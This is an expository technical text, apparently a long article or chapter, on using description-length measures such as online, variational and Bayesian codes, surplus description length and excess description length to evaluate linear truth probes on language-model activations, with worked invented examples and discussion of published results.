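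Suppose the first two probes have the same accuracies of 70% and 80% but always assign 99.9% probability to the answer they predict. Their labels then take 2.99 and 1.99 bits each, which is worse than ignoring the activations. The two blocks, which contain 48 of the 1,024 labels, take 111.7 bits instead of 36.8. This raises the total to 371 bits and lowers the compression from 3.46 to 2.76.

Blier and Ollivier saw this with a large image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. After 1,000 images, the network used fewer bits per label than the uniform code, but it took 5,000 images to offset the early losses and bring the total codelength below the uniform one. Many truth datasets are much smaller than that, so poor compression on one of them may reflect the first few probes, even if the later ones classify statements well.

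The simplest remedy is to penalize large weights. If the training loss is a sum over labels, a fixed penalty constrains the probe strongly when there are 16 labels and weakly when there are 512, which is usually desirable. If the loss is an average over labels, the penalty stays equally strong throughout, so a value that suits the first probe may be too restrictive for the last one.

Alice and Bob can also tune the penalty at each block boundary. They can split the labels already sent into parts, train on some and test on the others, and use the strength that works best. This adds nothing to the message, because Bob can run the same test. If Alice tuned the penalty on the block she is about to send, she would also have to send the chosen strength, because Bob doesn't have those labels yet.

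Blier and Ollivier's remedy is to switch between models during transmission. A simple version for truth probes uses the uniform code for any block on which the probe would do worse. Alice has to tell Bob which code she chose, which takes one bit per block, or six bits in the example. With the two overconfident probes, this would replace 111.7 bits with 48 and bring the total to about 313 bits.

### Order, and statements about the same entity

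The order of the statements matters most at the start. In the example, the first 128 labels are an eighth of the dataset but take up 29% of the message, and the number of bits needed for labels 17 to 32 depends on which 16 statements came first. Each ordering gives a valid codelength. The average over several, such as the ten reshuffles that Sun and colleagues use, estimates the expected length for a random order. The spread is worth reporting too, because a difference of ten bits between two layers means little if reshuffling changes either result by twenty bits. Using the same set of orderings for both layers removes some of this noise. If Alice sends only the shortest of ten versions, she has to add $\log_2 10$, or 3.3 bits, to identify it.

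A random shuffle creates another problem, because truth datasets often contain several statements about the same thing. Each city in Marks and Tegmark's data appears twice. Azaria and Mitchell's 930 statements about chemical elements cover at most 118 elements, so each element appears about eight times on average. After a random shuffle, many statements in the later blocks are about entities that also appear in statements Bob already has labels for.

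Related statements can lengthen or shorten the code. In the city data, the two labels for a city are always opposite. A linear probe that has associated "Paris" with "true" will shift its prediction for the second statement about Paris toward the wrong label, which lengthens the code. But if Bob knows how the dataset was built and which activations belong together, he can infer the second label from the first. He then needs only 512 bits for 1,024 labels, a compression of 2 without any information about truth. In datasets that repeat a fact in different words, even a linear probe could save bits by reusing the label it learned from the earlier statement.

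The code is still valid because Bob has the earlier labels, but recognising a familiar entity can now shorten or lengthen it, which changes what the codelength measures. Alice can prevent this by shuffling cities instead of statements and keeping both statements about a city in one block. A first block of 16 statements then covers eight cities. The probe assigns each statement in a block a probability without using any of that block's labels, so the first Paris label can't affect the number of bits needed for the second.

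Countries will still recur across blocks, because no useful set of blocks can confine each city and each country to a single block. The code therefore depends on how Marks and Tegmark chose the countries for the false statements, which should make the label of one statement about China little help in predicting the label of the next.

### Paying for the best layer and probe

Researchers usually run a probe on every layer and report the best one. With accuracy, there is no agreed way to correct for this search. With codelength, the correction is the charge, already mentioned, for telling Bob which layer Alice used. Grünwald and Roos give the general form. If $\pi(\gamma)$ is the weight that Alice and Bob assigned to option $\gamma$ before seeing the labels, she picks the option that minimises

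$$-\log \pi(\gamma) - \log \bar p_\gamma(z^n),$$

where the second term is the codelength of the data $z^n$ under that option. With equal weights on 32 layers, this gives the same 5 bits as before. If Alice also chose among three kinds of probe and four penalty strengths, there would be 384 options and the charge would be 8.6 bits. The invented total would become 304.6 bits and the compression 3.36.

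These extra bits correct for the luck involved in trying many codes. The earlier limit of $2^{-k}$ on the chance of saving more than $k$ bits on coin-flip labels applies to a single code. Trying 384 codes raises the limit to $384\times 2^{-k}$, and adding $\log_2 384$ bits to the codelength brings it back to $2^{-k}$. This correction is small compared with the 728 bits saved in the example, but it could easily exceed the difference between two neighbouring layers. It has to count every setting the researcher tried, including unreported ones. A graph of the codelength at each layer needs no correction, because it doesn't select the best layer.

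Unequal weights can reduce the number of bits needed to specify a layer that Alice and Bob have good reason to choose. If earlier work points to layer 16, they might give it a weight of 1/4, so choosing it takes 2 bits, while choosing any other layer takes more than 5. They can also avoid sending the choice at all by basing it on labels already sent. At the end of each block, they both check which layer would have given the shortest code so far and use that layer for the next block.

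### Tests against sources of known length

Researchers have no known correct codelength for real truth labels, but they can check the method on labels whose information content they know. The easiest test uses coin flips, which almost never compress by more than a few bits, as Blier and Ollivier prove. If a program appears to send 1,024 coin-flip labels in 900 bits, it almost certainly contains an error, such as a boundary that lets the probe train on labels it is about to predict. This test can't detect the effects of repeated entities, because independent coin flips remove any relation between the two labels for Paris.

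David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026) ran a more demanding test in *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, which studies how much information fine-tuning adds to a frozen language model. They built an artificial task with 192 combinations of a family and an item, each assigned one of 16 possible labels, so that one random label contains 4 bits. They taught the model 128 of these combinations and varied only the rule that generated the labels. In the simplest condition, a single random draw determined every label (4 bits), and in the most complex there were 128 independent draws (512 bits). The other three conditions had 64, 128 and 256 bits.

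Their code was a conditional prequential code, which counts the bits needed by a receiver who already has the frozen model. It put the five sources in the correct order, with estimates between 1.1 and 3.5 times the known length. David and colleagues report this result for a version that could return to the frozen model on later blocks whenever that took fewer bits, much like the fallback to the uniform code described above. The test therefore supports prequential coding with a safeguard against bad intermediate models, and is weaker evidence for the plain version.

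The known lengths in this test were also far apart, with each source at least twice as long as the one before, so the correct ordering doesn't establish that the method can rank two layers whose codelengths differ by 10%. The overestimates also affect claims about absolute codelength. If the same range of overestimates applied to truth probes, labels measured at 296 bits could need anywhere between 85 and 269 bits. That range may not apply, since David and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on arbitrary associations, whereas a truth probe is a small classifier trained to find a regularity that the activations may already contain.

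## The variational code and the price of a direction

In the online code, Alice pays for the probe indirectly, through the poor predictions of the early blocks. The variational code charges for the weights themselves. Before looking at the labels, Alice and Bob agree on a prior $\alpha$, a probability distribution over weight vectors. Training then produces a second distribution $\beta$, which favours weights that predict the labels well. The message has length

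$$L_\beta^{\text{var}}(y_{1:n}\mid x_{1:n}) = \mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\Big[-\sum_{i=1}^n \log_2 p_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)\Big].$$

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log_2 \beta(\theta)/\alpha(\theta)$ over weights drawn from $\beta$. It is zero if $\beta$ equals the prior $\alpha$, and it grows as $\beta$ narrows or moves away. The second term is the usual code length of the labels, averaged over the same draws. Training minimises the sum, so it moves a weight's distribution away from the prior only if this saves more bits on the labels than it adds to the divergence. The variational code doesn't split the data into blocks, so the order of the statements doesn't matter.

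### How Alice gets bits back

A precise weight takes many bits, which is why the plain two-part code fails for truth probes. The bits-back argument, which goes back to Hinton and van Camp in 1993, explains how Alice avoids most of that cost:

1. Alice takes another message that she wants to send anyway, written in random-looking bits, and uses those bits to pick a weight vector from $\beta$.
2. She sends the weights to Bob at very fine precision, using a code based on $\alpha$.
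3. She sends the labels using the probe with those weights.
4. Bob now has the labels, so he repeats Alice's training and obtains $\beta$. He works out which random bits lead to the weights he received, and so recovers part of the other message for free.

Suppose the prior for a weight is uniform over $2^{32}$ steps, and $\beta$ is uniform over one thirty-second of them. Sending the weight takes 32 bits, but Bob recovers the 27 bits that Alice used to pick it, so the weight adds a net 5 bits to the code. Halving the step size adds one bit to both figures, so the net stays at 5. If $\beta$ covers the whole range, Bob recovers every bit. Weights that need little precision therefore add few bits, and a weight that the labels don't constrain at all adds none.

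Blier and Ollivier demonstrate this on images of handwritten digits. Their network could fit random labels perfectly with ordinary training. When they trained it on random labels with the variational objective, the KL term fell to zero and the codelength converged to that of the uniform code. With the real labels, the code was shorter than the uniform code, and about half of it encoded the weights.

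*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* explains that the KL term also appears in PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data.

### Five bits per weight

A classical estimate of the number of bits needed to encode a probe's weights starts from how precisely $n$ labels can determine each weight. The uncertainty usually shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so digits beyond that precision are wasted. Specifying a weight to one part in $\sqrt n$ takes $\tfrac12\log_2 n$ bits, and $k$ weights take $\tfrac k2\log_2 n$. With 1,024 labels, this is 5 bits per weight, or 20,480 bits for a linear probe with 4,096 weights. The uniform code sends the labels in 1,024 bits, so the probe could save at most 1,024 bits.

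If this estimate applied, no linear probe of that size could compress the labels. But it describes what happens when the number of weights stays fixed and the number of labels grows. Grünwald and Roos give the fuller version for a code that averages over weights with prior density $w$:

$$-\log \bar p(y) \approx -\log p_{\hat\theta}(y) + \frac{k}{2}\log\frac{n}{2\pi} + \frac12\log|I(\hat\theta)| - \log w(\hat\theta).$$

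Here $\hat\theta$ is the best-fitting weight vector, and the Fisher information matrix $I$ measures how sharply the data determine the weights in each direction. The approximation requires $\hat\theta$ to stay within a bounded region. When a flat boundary separates the true statements from the false ones, no finite $\hat\theta$ exists, because larger weights always fit better.

The third term fails too. A set of 1,024 activations spans at most 1,024 directions, so the weights can change in at least 3,072 other directions without affecting any prediction. The determinant $|I|$ is therefore zero, and its logarithm is minus infinity. The variational code avoids this problem because it can leave $\beta$ equal to the prior in those other directions, which adds nothing to the code length.

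In the classical setting, the prior matters less as $n$ grows, because its term stays about the same size while $\tfrac k2\log n$ increases. When there are more weights than labels, many weight vectors fit the labels, and the codelength depends on how much probability the prior assigns to those that predict well.

### Why small differences are expensive

The usual prior makes every weight an independent Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. If $\beta$ is also Gaussian, with mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $s_j$ for weight $j$, the divergence in bits is

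$$\mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\alpha)=\sum_j\left[\log_2\frac{\sigma}{s_j}+\frac{s_j^2+\mu_j^2-\sigma^2}{2\sigma^2\ln 2}\right].$$

A weight that keeps the prior's mean and width takes no bits to encode. One with mean $\sigma$ and width $\sigma/32$ takes 5.0 bits, in line with the classical estimate.

The means contribute $\|\mu\|^2/(2\sigma^2\ln 2)$, or about $0.72\,\|\mu\|^2/\sigma^2$ bits. This term depends on the mean weight vector only through its length, so a direction spread over all 4,096 entries of the activation adds as many bits as one confined to a single entry if the two vectors have the same length.

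The weight vector must be longer when the true and false statements lie closer together along the direction. Suppose $\sigma=1$ and the probe should give the average true statement a probability of 90%, which means log-odds of 2.2. If the means of the true and false activations are 2 units apart along the direction, the weight vector needs a length of 2.2, and the means of the weights add 3.5 bits to the codelength. If a second direction separates the statements equally well but every distance along it is ten times smaller, the weight vector has to be ten times longer, and the means of the weights add 348 bits, a third of the uniform codelength.

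A wider prior would let Alice encode long weight vectors in fewer bits. It would also add more random variation to the weights in every other direction, which would disturb the predictions unless she used extra bits to narrow $\beta$ there as well. Blier and Ollivier used a standard deviation of 0.05 because it gave the shortest codes. If Alice tunes the width this way, her choice adds a few bits, as the choice of layer does. The code length also depends on the units of the activations. Under a fixed prior, multiplying every activation by ten reduces the bits needed for the same direction by a factor of a hundred.

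### Dense, sparse and restricted probes

A Gaussian prior suits a truth direction that gives a small weight to every entry of the activation. If only a few entries matter, a sparse prior, which expects most weights to be near zero, may give a shorter code. In a simple version, Alice lists the entries that the probe uses and then sends their weights at 5 bits each. Listing 10 of 4,096 entries takes 98 bits and their weights take 50, so the whole probe takes 148 bits. With 100 entries, the list takes 674 bits and the weights take 500, and the total of 1,174 bits is already longer than the uniform code.

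Louizos, Ullrich and Welling (2017), in *Bayesian Compression for Deep Learning*, used smoother priors with a similar effect. Each group of weights has its own random scale, and training can shrink a scale until the whole group drops out. In a neural network, a group is all the weights attached to one unit. A linear truth probe with a single output has only one weight per activation entry, so each group is a single weight. Louizos and colleagues tried two distributions for the scales, which lead to the horseshoe prior, which pulls weights towards zero but lets a few stay large, and the log-uniform prior, whose density is proportional to $1/|w|$.

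The log-uniform prior removes the penalty on long weight vectors. The KL term for a weight depends only on the ratio of its mean to its standard deviation, so it need not be larger for a direction with small differences than for one with large differences. But no constant makes $1/|w|$ integrate to one, so the prior isn't a probability distribution and defines no code. Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, concluded that description length can't explain why this prior removes weights.

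Cutting off very small and very large weights gives a proper prior, but the results depend on the cutoffs. Hron and colleagues analyzed a logistic model with one weight and one observation. As the allowed range widens, the average weight can tend to zero, to any positive number or to infinity, depending on how fast each end moves.

*Structured Bayesian Pruning via Log-Normal Multiplicative Noise* (2017) notes that the KL term for a Gaussian $\beta$ is still meaningful up to an infinite constant. Two layers probed with the same number of weights share that constant, so the difference between their code lengths can be informative. Their compression relative to the uniform code is not informative, because it depends on the value that replaces the constant. The formula in Louizos and colleagues' paper sets this value so that a weight lost entirely in noise adds nothing to the code length. The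 horseshoe prior avoids the problem because it is a proper distribution.

The third option is to shrink the probe before training. A probe on the first 10 principal components, the activations' main directions of variation, has 10 weights, which take about 50 bits to encode at 5 bits each. With 100 labels per weight, the classical estimate is reasonable unless the labels are perfectly separable. However, these components may reflect topic or sentence length, and truth may be encoded outside them.

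Blier and Ollivier applied the same idea to whole networks, using earlier work that trained them in random subspaces. A digit classifier reached 90% accuracy with 290 free parameters. At 32 bits each, these parameters take 9,280 bits, compared with 199,000 for the uniform code, although the first figure excludes the bits needed to encode the labels. Random subspaces are less promising for a linear truth probe, because 10 random dimensions out of 4,096 contain very little of any particular direction.

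Alice and Bob can also centre a Gaussian prior on a truth direction from an earlier dataset. The number of bits needed to encode the means then depends on their squared distance from that direction, so the means take almost no bits if the direction carries over nearly unchanged.

### How tight is the variational code?

All these figures depend on training finding a good $\beta$. Researchers disagree about how close variational codes come to the shortest available code. Blier and Ollivier found them much longer than online codes on images, while Voita and Titov found the two similar on language tasks. In the table, coreference means deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing, and the relation task is to identify how two marked words are connected.

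| Labels | Variational (kilobits) | Online (kilobits) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 22.2 | 4.10 | 5.4 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 89.0 | 45.3 | 2.0 |
| Parts of speech, ELMo layer 1 | 85 | 96 | 0.89 |
| Coreference, ELMo layer 1 | 50.3 | 51 | 0.99 |
| Relations, ELMo layer 1 | 8.0 | 8.8 | 0.91 |

Voita and Titov called the agreement "rather surprising" and speculated that the particular variational method might explain the earlier result, but they didn't test this. The image comparison also mixed the effect of the code with the effect of the network, because Blier and Ollivier chose the best network separately for each code. The variational code worked best with small networks, and the online code with much deeper ones. Voita and Titov started from the same probe architecture for both codes.

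Blier and Ollivier considered several reasons why the variational code is longer than the online code. The variational codelength exceeds the Bayesian codelength, which averages the probability of the labels over the whole prior, by exactly $\mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\text{posterior})$. (Their paper prints the two arguments in reverse order.) The posterior is the prior updated by the labels, so the excess is large if training stops short of the best $\beta$ or if the permitted shapes of $\beta$ fit the posterior badly. The Bayesian code might also be longer than the online code. They thought the prior was an unlikely cause, but they tested only Gaussian priors, so it remains open whether a sparse prior would have helped.

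The shape of $\beta$ could matter a great deal for truth probes. Blier and Ollivier's $\beta$ treats the weights as independent, so it can't be narrow along a direction spread evenly over all the weights without narrowing every one of them. If a truth direction is spread evenly over 4,096 entries, the labels narrow the posterior by a factor of 32 along that direction and nowhere else, and the posterior is exactly Gaussian, then the best independent $\beta$ gives a message about 650 bits longer than the Bayesian code. A logistic probe's posterior is only roughly Gaussian, so the actual difference would not be exactly this, but a long variational code could easily result from the independence assumption. Rotating the activations onto their principal components helps if the truth direction then falls on a few of them. Alternatively, $\beta$ can include correlations between weights, and with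 1,024 statements it needs them only within the 1,024 directions that the activations span.

The method Voita and Titov took from Louizos and colleagues also treats weights as independent once their scales are fixed, so independence alone doesn't explain the disagreement. Voita and Titov say only that their priors induce sparsity. If they used the log-uniform version, their variational totals depend on an arbitrary constant, and the close match in kilobits is weaker evidence that both codes are tight.

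The two codes also match less closely than the totals suggest. They rank ELMo's two upper layers differently on two of seven tasks, named entities and relations. On coreference, the only task with two possible labels, they give opposite results on whether training improved ELMo's second layer. The variational code is longer for the trained layer than for one with random weights (56.8 versus 54.3 kilobits), while the online code is shorter (55 versus 65). The relation data had only 6,851 labels, so the first online probe trained on about seven examples. On this task, the online code for the plain word embeddings was 38% longer than the variational one, probably in part because the early probes had so little data. Truth datasets are often even smaller, so neither code can safely be used to check the other.

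### Choosing the probe by its evidence

Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, worked with the Bayesian quantity itself. The *evidence* for a set of activations and a type of probe is the probability of all the labels, averaged over the prior on the probe's weights. Its negative logarithm in base 2 is the Bayesian codelength. It also splits into a sum over labels:

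$$-\log_2 p(y_{1:n}\mid x_{1:n}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p(y_i\mid x_{1:n},\,y_{1:i-1}).$$

The evidence is thus an online code that updates after every label. Each prediction averages over all plausible weights instead of relying on one trained probe, which keeps the early predictions from being overconfident. The total code length is the same for every order of the statements.

Immer and colleagues choose the number of probe layers and the strength of the penalty on the weights separately for each representation, rather than using the same probe for all of them, and report the highest evidence found. In 28 tasks on grammar and sentence meaning, random vectors never beat a trained model's representations. Linear probes were seldom the best choice for tasks on words and grammatical relations, and they could also overfit. On German parts of speech, weak penalties caused a large gap between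 training and test loss and lowered the evidence. When each weight had its own penalty, many weights in the best linear probe for English parts of speech were practically zero.

For truth, this approach would use the labels to choose between a linear and a multilayer probe. Higher evidence for the linear probe would support a linear encoding better than equal accuracy would, since the evidence already accounts for the larger probe's flexibility. But Alice also has to tell Bob which penalty she chose. A single strength adds only a few bits, whereas fitting a separate strength to each of 4,096 weights gives her more adjustable numbers than there are labels, and the resulting evidence is no longer the length of a message that Bob could decode. Researchers also have to approximate the evidence for a logistic probe. Immer and colleagues used a method from David MacKay that fits a Gaussian around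 the best weights. Unlike the variational code, this doesn't guarantee an upper bound on the Bayesian codelength.

The task closest to truth in their experiments was BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. A linear probe had the highest evidence for every representation, but that evidence was not much higher than for random vectors. Immer and colleagues suggest that the probes made little use of the representations and mostly predicted the more common answer, perhaps because averaging over all the tokens in a passage had removed the useful information. So we can learn little about how an answer is encoded from a preference for a linear probe, unless the code is also clearly shorter than one that doesn't use the activations.

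## Learning curves and how few labels a probe needs

A learning curve plots a probe's loss on unseen statements against the number of labels used to train it. The online codelength is the area under this curve. Alice encodes each label with a probe trained on the labels before it, so the expected number of bits for that label is the height of the curve at that point. If $\ell(i)$ is the average loss, in bits, after training on $i$ labels, then

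$$\mathbb{E}\big[L^{\text{online}}\big]=\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\ell(i).$$

When Alice sends the labels in blocks, the curve becomes a staircase. Each block is a rectangle whose width is the number of labels in it and whose height is the average loss of the probe that encodes them.

Voita and Titov relate the online code to the area under a curve of accuracy, but the code's length equals the area under a learning curve only if the curve plots loss in bits against training-set size on a linear axis. On the logarithmic axis that researchers often use for training-set size, the last block of the earlier example would look as wide as the block before it, although it contains twice as many labels.

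### A slower probe with the same final loss

Suppose a probe on a second layer of the same model learns more slowly than the one in the 296-bit example but ends at the same loss. These losses are also invented.

| Statements | Fast probe, bits per label | Fast probe, bits for the block | Slow probe, bits per label | Slow probe, bits for the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 1.00 | 16.0 | 1.00 | 16.0 |
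| 17–32 | 0.90 | 14.4 | 1.00 | 16.0 |
| 33–64 | 0.70 | 22.4 | 0.98 | 31.4 |
| 65–128 | 0.50 | 32.0 | 0.90 | 57.6 |
| 129–256 | 0.35 | 44.8 | 0.75 | 96.0 |
| 257–512 | 0.25 | 64.0 | 0.50 | 128.0 |
| 513–1,024 | 0.20 | 102.4 | 0.20 | 102.4 |
| Total | | 296.0 | | 447.4 |

Both probes would have a loss of 0.20 if trained on 512 statements and tested on the other 512, and they could easily have the same accuracy. But the slow probe's code is 151 bits longer, and its compression is 2.29, compared with 3.46 for the other probe.

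The two probes differ only in model codelength. The earlier estimate of this quantity subtracted the final probe's loss on its training labels from the total codelength, but that loss depends heavily on the weight penalty. Loss on unseen statements is a steadier baseline to subtract. It is 0.20 bits per label, or 204.8 bits for 1,024 labels, which leaves a model codelength of 91 bits for the fast probe and 243 for the slow one.

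### Rankings that change with the size of the dataset

The area under a learning curve depends on where the curve stops, so a larger dataset can change which of two layers scores better. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) raised this objection to both codelength and validation accuracy in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*.

| Labels | Loss of C after training on them | Loss of D after training on them | Bits to send them with C | Bits to send them with D |
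|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| 32 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 25.6 | 32.0 |
| 64 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 38.4 | 64.0 |
| 128 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 57.6 | 121.6 |
| 256 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 96.0 | 198.4 |
| 512 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 172.8 | 275.2 |
| 1,024 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 326.4 | 326.4 |
| 2,048 | – | – | 633.6 | 428.8 |

A probe on layer C learns from very few labels, but its loss never falls below 0.3. A probe on layer D needs more labels, but its loss ends at 0.1. With 256 labels, C's code is about half as long as D's. The codes are equally long at 1,024 labels, and at 2,048 D's is a third shorter.

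The codelengths cross much later than the losses. After 256 labels the probes have equal loss, but D's code is then 102 bits longer, and D needs several hundred more labels to make up the difference. A researcher with 600 statements would find a shorter codelength for C but a lower final loss for D.

Whitney and colleagues give a theoretical example of the same pattern. Each input is a string of $d$ bits, and its label is the parity of a fixed, unknown subset of them (whether the number of ones in the subset is odd or even). One representation is the correct label with random errors added, and the other is the raw string. The noisy label is useful immediately but never improves, whereas the raw string is useless until the learner has seen $d$ independent examples and can solve a system of equations to predict every label. If the noisy label is wrong 10% of the time, encoding each correct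 label from it takes 0.469 bits, while encoding all the labels from the raw string takes about $d$ bits in total. The noisy label therefore gives the shorter code until the number of labels $n$ reaches roughly $2.1d$.

They also found that the ranking of representations reversed on real data as the number of labels grew. With 60 labelled images of handwritten digits, an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct the digits, gave the shortest code at 94 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits). Features from a network trained on small photographs took 123 nats. With 31,936 images, the photograph features took only 2,165 nats, against 4,898 for the autoencoder. The autoencoder's code was still slightly shorter than the raw pixels' at that size, although the pixels by then gave the lower loss (0.10 against 0.13).

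When probes predicted parts of speech from ELMo, layer 0, whose word vectors ignore context, had the shortest code for 461 labels. For 474,838 labels, layer 1 had the shortest code, and layer 0's was 76% longer. A researcher with only the 461 labels would therefore have chosen the wrong layer. Many truth datasets are closer in size to the smaller sample, although a task with two possible labels probably needs fewer examples than one with dozens of tags, so the ranking of layers might change with fewer labels for truth.

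A researcher can easily solve part of this problem by reporting the running total that the online code produces at every block boundary. These totals will show any crossing within the dataset, but not one that would occur only with more labels.

### Counting only down to a chosen loss

Whitney and colleagues propose fixing the quality of the probe instead of the size of the dataset. The researcher picks a tolerance $\varepsilon$, a loss low enough to count as solving the task. The *surplus description length* is the area between the learning curve and a horizontal line at $\varepsilon$:

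$$\mathrm{SDL}(\varepsilon)=\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\max\big(0,\;\ell(i)-\varepsilon\big).$$

The *$\varepsilon$ sample complexity* is the number of labels at which the curve reaches that line:

$$\varepsilon\mathrm{SC}=\min\{n:\ell(n)\le\varepsilon\}.$$

If more labels never make the probe worse on average, both measures stop changing once the learning curve reaches the tolerance $\varepsilon$. In the first example, with $\varepsilon=0.2$, the surplus description lengths equal the model costs, 91 and 243 bits.

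For layers C and D, the ranking now depends on the tolerance. At $\varepsilon=0.3$, C needs 64 labels and has a surplus of 19 bits, while D needs 256 labels and has a surplus of 122 bits. At $\varepsilon=0.2$, D needs 512 labels and has a surplus of 173 bits. C hasn't reached 0.2 after 1,024 labels, and if its loss stays at 0.3, its surplus grows by 0.1 bits with every further label. The researcher still has to choose a tolerance, but that is a choice about how good a truth probe should be, which is easier to defend than letting the size of the dataset determine the ranking.

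With too few labels, these measures give only lower bounds. At $\varepsilon=0.2$ and 256 labels, the researcher could report only that C needs more than 45 bits and D more than 147. These bounds don't rank the layers, whereas the ordinary codelength would have put C first. Whitney and colleagues consider such rankings premature. In their ELMo experiment, with a tolerance of 0.1 nats, layer 1 needed 237,967 labels and layer 2 needed 474,838, while layer 0 never reached the tolerance. Their surplus figures for this task look too small. They print 2,765 nats for layer 1, but its codelength of 52,649 nats implies a surplus of at least 5,165.

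Their recipe for setting $\varepsilon$, which is to train a large model on the raw data and use its validation loss, doesn't suit truth. Garg's classifiers, given only the wording, stayed near chance on most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, so this recipe could give a tolerance close to one bit, which a probe would meet before seeing any labels. It makes more sense to use the loss of a useful probe, such as 0.469 bits for the calibrated 90% probe described earlier.

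Sample complexity can also be defined using accuracy instead of loss, for example as the number of labels a probe needs to reach 90% accuracy. Readers can read this number off a published accuracy curve, but they need the loss to compute surplus description length.

### Excess description length

A small dataset may never show the loss a probe could eventually reach. Donoway, Joren and colleagues deal with this in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* by using the loss that the final model does achieve:

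$$\mathrm{EDL}=L^{\text{online}}-n\,\ell_{\text{test}}.$$

Here $\ell_{\text{test}}$ is the final model's average loss on new examples from the same distribution. If a probe trained on all 1,024 labels in the first example still has a loss of 0.20, then 91 and 243 bits are also the excess description lengths. If the fast probe's loss falls to 0.18, its excess rises to 112 bits, so the researcher has to hold back enough labels to measure the test loss reasonably precisely.

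The excess also equals the sum, over all labels, of the loss of the model that encoded each label minus the loss of the final model. Its average over runs is never negative if training is *population-monotonic*, meaning that no update raises the expected loss on new data. Donoway and colleagues list ways this condition can fail, such as using too large a learning rate or training long after the model has begun to overfit. Even when the condition holds, the excess in a single run can be slightly negative by chance.

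Random labels should give an excess near zero. If the labels are coin flips and the predictions stay near 50%, the code takes about $n$ bits, and the final model would also need about $n$ bits for $n$ new labels. Donoway and colleagues add that this holds even if the model memorises its training labels, because memorising leaves the test loss unchanged. Memorising does leave test accuracy unchanged here, but it can raise the test loss. Suppose a probe memorises coin-flip labels and then gives 99.9% probability to one answer on every new statement. The code uses an average of 4.98 bits per label from the second block onwards, and the final probe would need the same for new labels. The first 16 labels are sent with a uniform code, which takes one bit each. For 1,024 labels, the message is therefore about 5,040 bits long, which is about 64 bits shorter than the final probe would need for 1,024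 new labels, so the excess is about −64 bits.

This probe violates the population-monotonic condition, because training made it worse than guessing. Shuffling the labels is still a good check on a truth probe, but a large deviation from zero in either direction may come from overconfidence or a bug in the code.

### Eliciting, teaching and probing

Donoway and colleagues developed the measure to study whether fine-tuning, which changes the language model's own weights, *elicits* an ability the model already has or *teaches* it a new one. Both can produce the same rise in accuracy. When fine-tuning elicits an ability, the excess is small compared with the improvement, and the excess per example falls steadily as the dataset grows. When it teaches a new ability, the total excess is larger, and the excess per example may rise at first.

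*Bits That Count* tests this on several model families, with tasks that include arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. Eliciting an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to comparable performance, and in many cases a single example unlocked a large share of the maximum performance. Donoway and colleagues also taught a model a skill before training it on a related task. This made the later training look like eliciting, and reduced the information needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. The intervention is stronger evidence than the correlation alone, because the experimenters controlled whether the model had the skill.

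A toy case from the theory helps explain why a few labels can be enough. A true/false label adds at most one bit to the excess, but it can rule out many candidate rules at once. If Bob already had a short list of possible truth directions, a single statement on which they disagreed might settle which one to use, and every later label would then add little to the code length.

The same arithmetic applies to probes. When both the excess and the final loss are low, the probe needed few labels to find a good rule in the activations, which can naturally be called elicitation. However, the fine-tuning results depend on a starting model that already contains knowledge, whereas a truth probe usually starts with none. Excess per label initially rises for both invented probes in the first example. With the loss at each block boundary as the baseline for the labels up to that point, the fast probe's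 excess peaks at 0.33 bits per label after 64 labels, and the slow probe's at 0.47 after 512. By the fine-tuning criterion, both might look like teaching, although the language model has not changed. The position of the peak distinguishes the probes better than the initial rise, which both show.

A high excess doesn't show that the model lacks information about truth either. The information may be in a form that a linear probe can't use, or truth may lie along different directions for different topics. Donoway and colleagues describe a related toy case, where the learner must see an example of every concept before it can generalise fully. With six equally common topics, it takes about 15 random statements on average to see each topic at least once, and learning a useful direction for each would take many more. A probe trained on all six topics could therefore have a slow learning curve even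 if each topic were easy to learn on its own.

The thresholds for excess per trained parameter don't transfer to probes either. Donoway and colleagues found that fine-tuning only a few parameters starts to fall behind full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter for eliciting and above 1 for teaching. A linear probe with 4,096 weights and 1,024 labels can't exceed 0.25 bits per weight unless its code is longer than the uniform code. The invented probes have 0.02 and 0.06 bits per weight, so both fall in the eliciting range simply because the dataset is small.

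### How many labels truth probes have needed

The few-label results on truth are reported as accuracies. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared the effect of more labels with that of more varied ones. They assembled 49 datasets of correct and incorrect answers, covering 17 tasks. They trained linear probes on 41 datasets from 14 of the tasks and tested them on the eight from the other three, which were answering questions from memory, summarization and sentence completion. The probes read the outputs of selected attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) in LLaMA2-7b-chat.

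With up to 800 training examples per dataset, logistic regression averaged 69.2% accuracy on the new tasks and the mass-mean probe averaged 70.5%, compared with 64.8% for asking the model directly. Accuracy stayed comparable when Liu, Chen and colleagues cut the training data to 10 examples per dataset, but generally rose when they added more training tasks. A logistic probe trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, scored 82.3% on held-out TruthfulQA questions but 54.4%, close to chance, on the eight other datasets.

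Ten examples from each of 41 datasets add up to 410 labels. The method also chose its attention heads by their accuracy on validation sets of 100 examples per dataset, which took up to 4,100 more labels. In an online code, Bob would need those labels too, or Alice would have to tell him which heads to use. The result therefore supports the claim that variety matters more than volume, but it does not support saying that a truth probe needs only ten labels.

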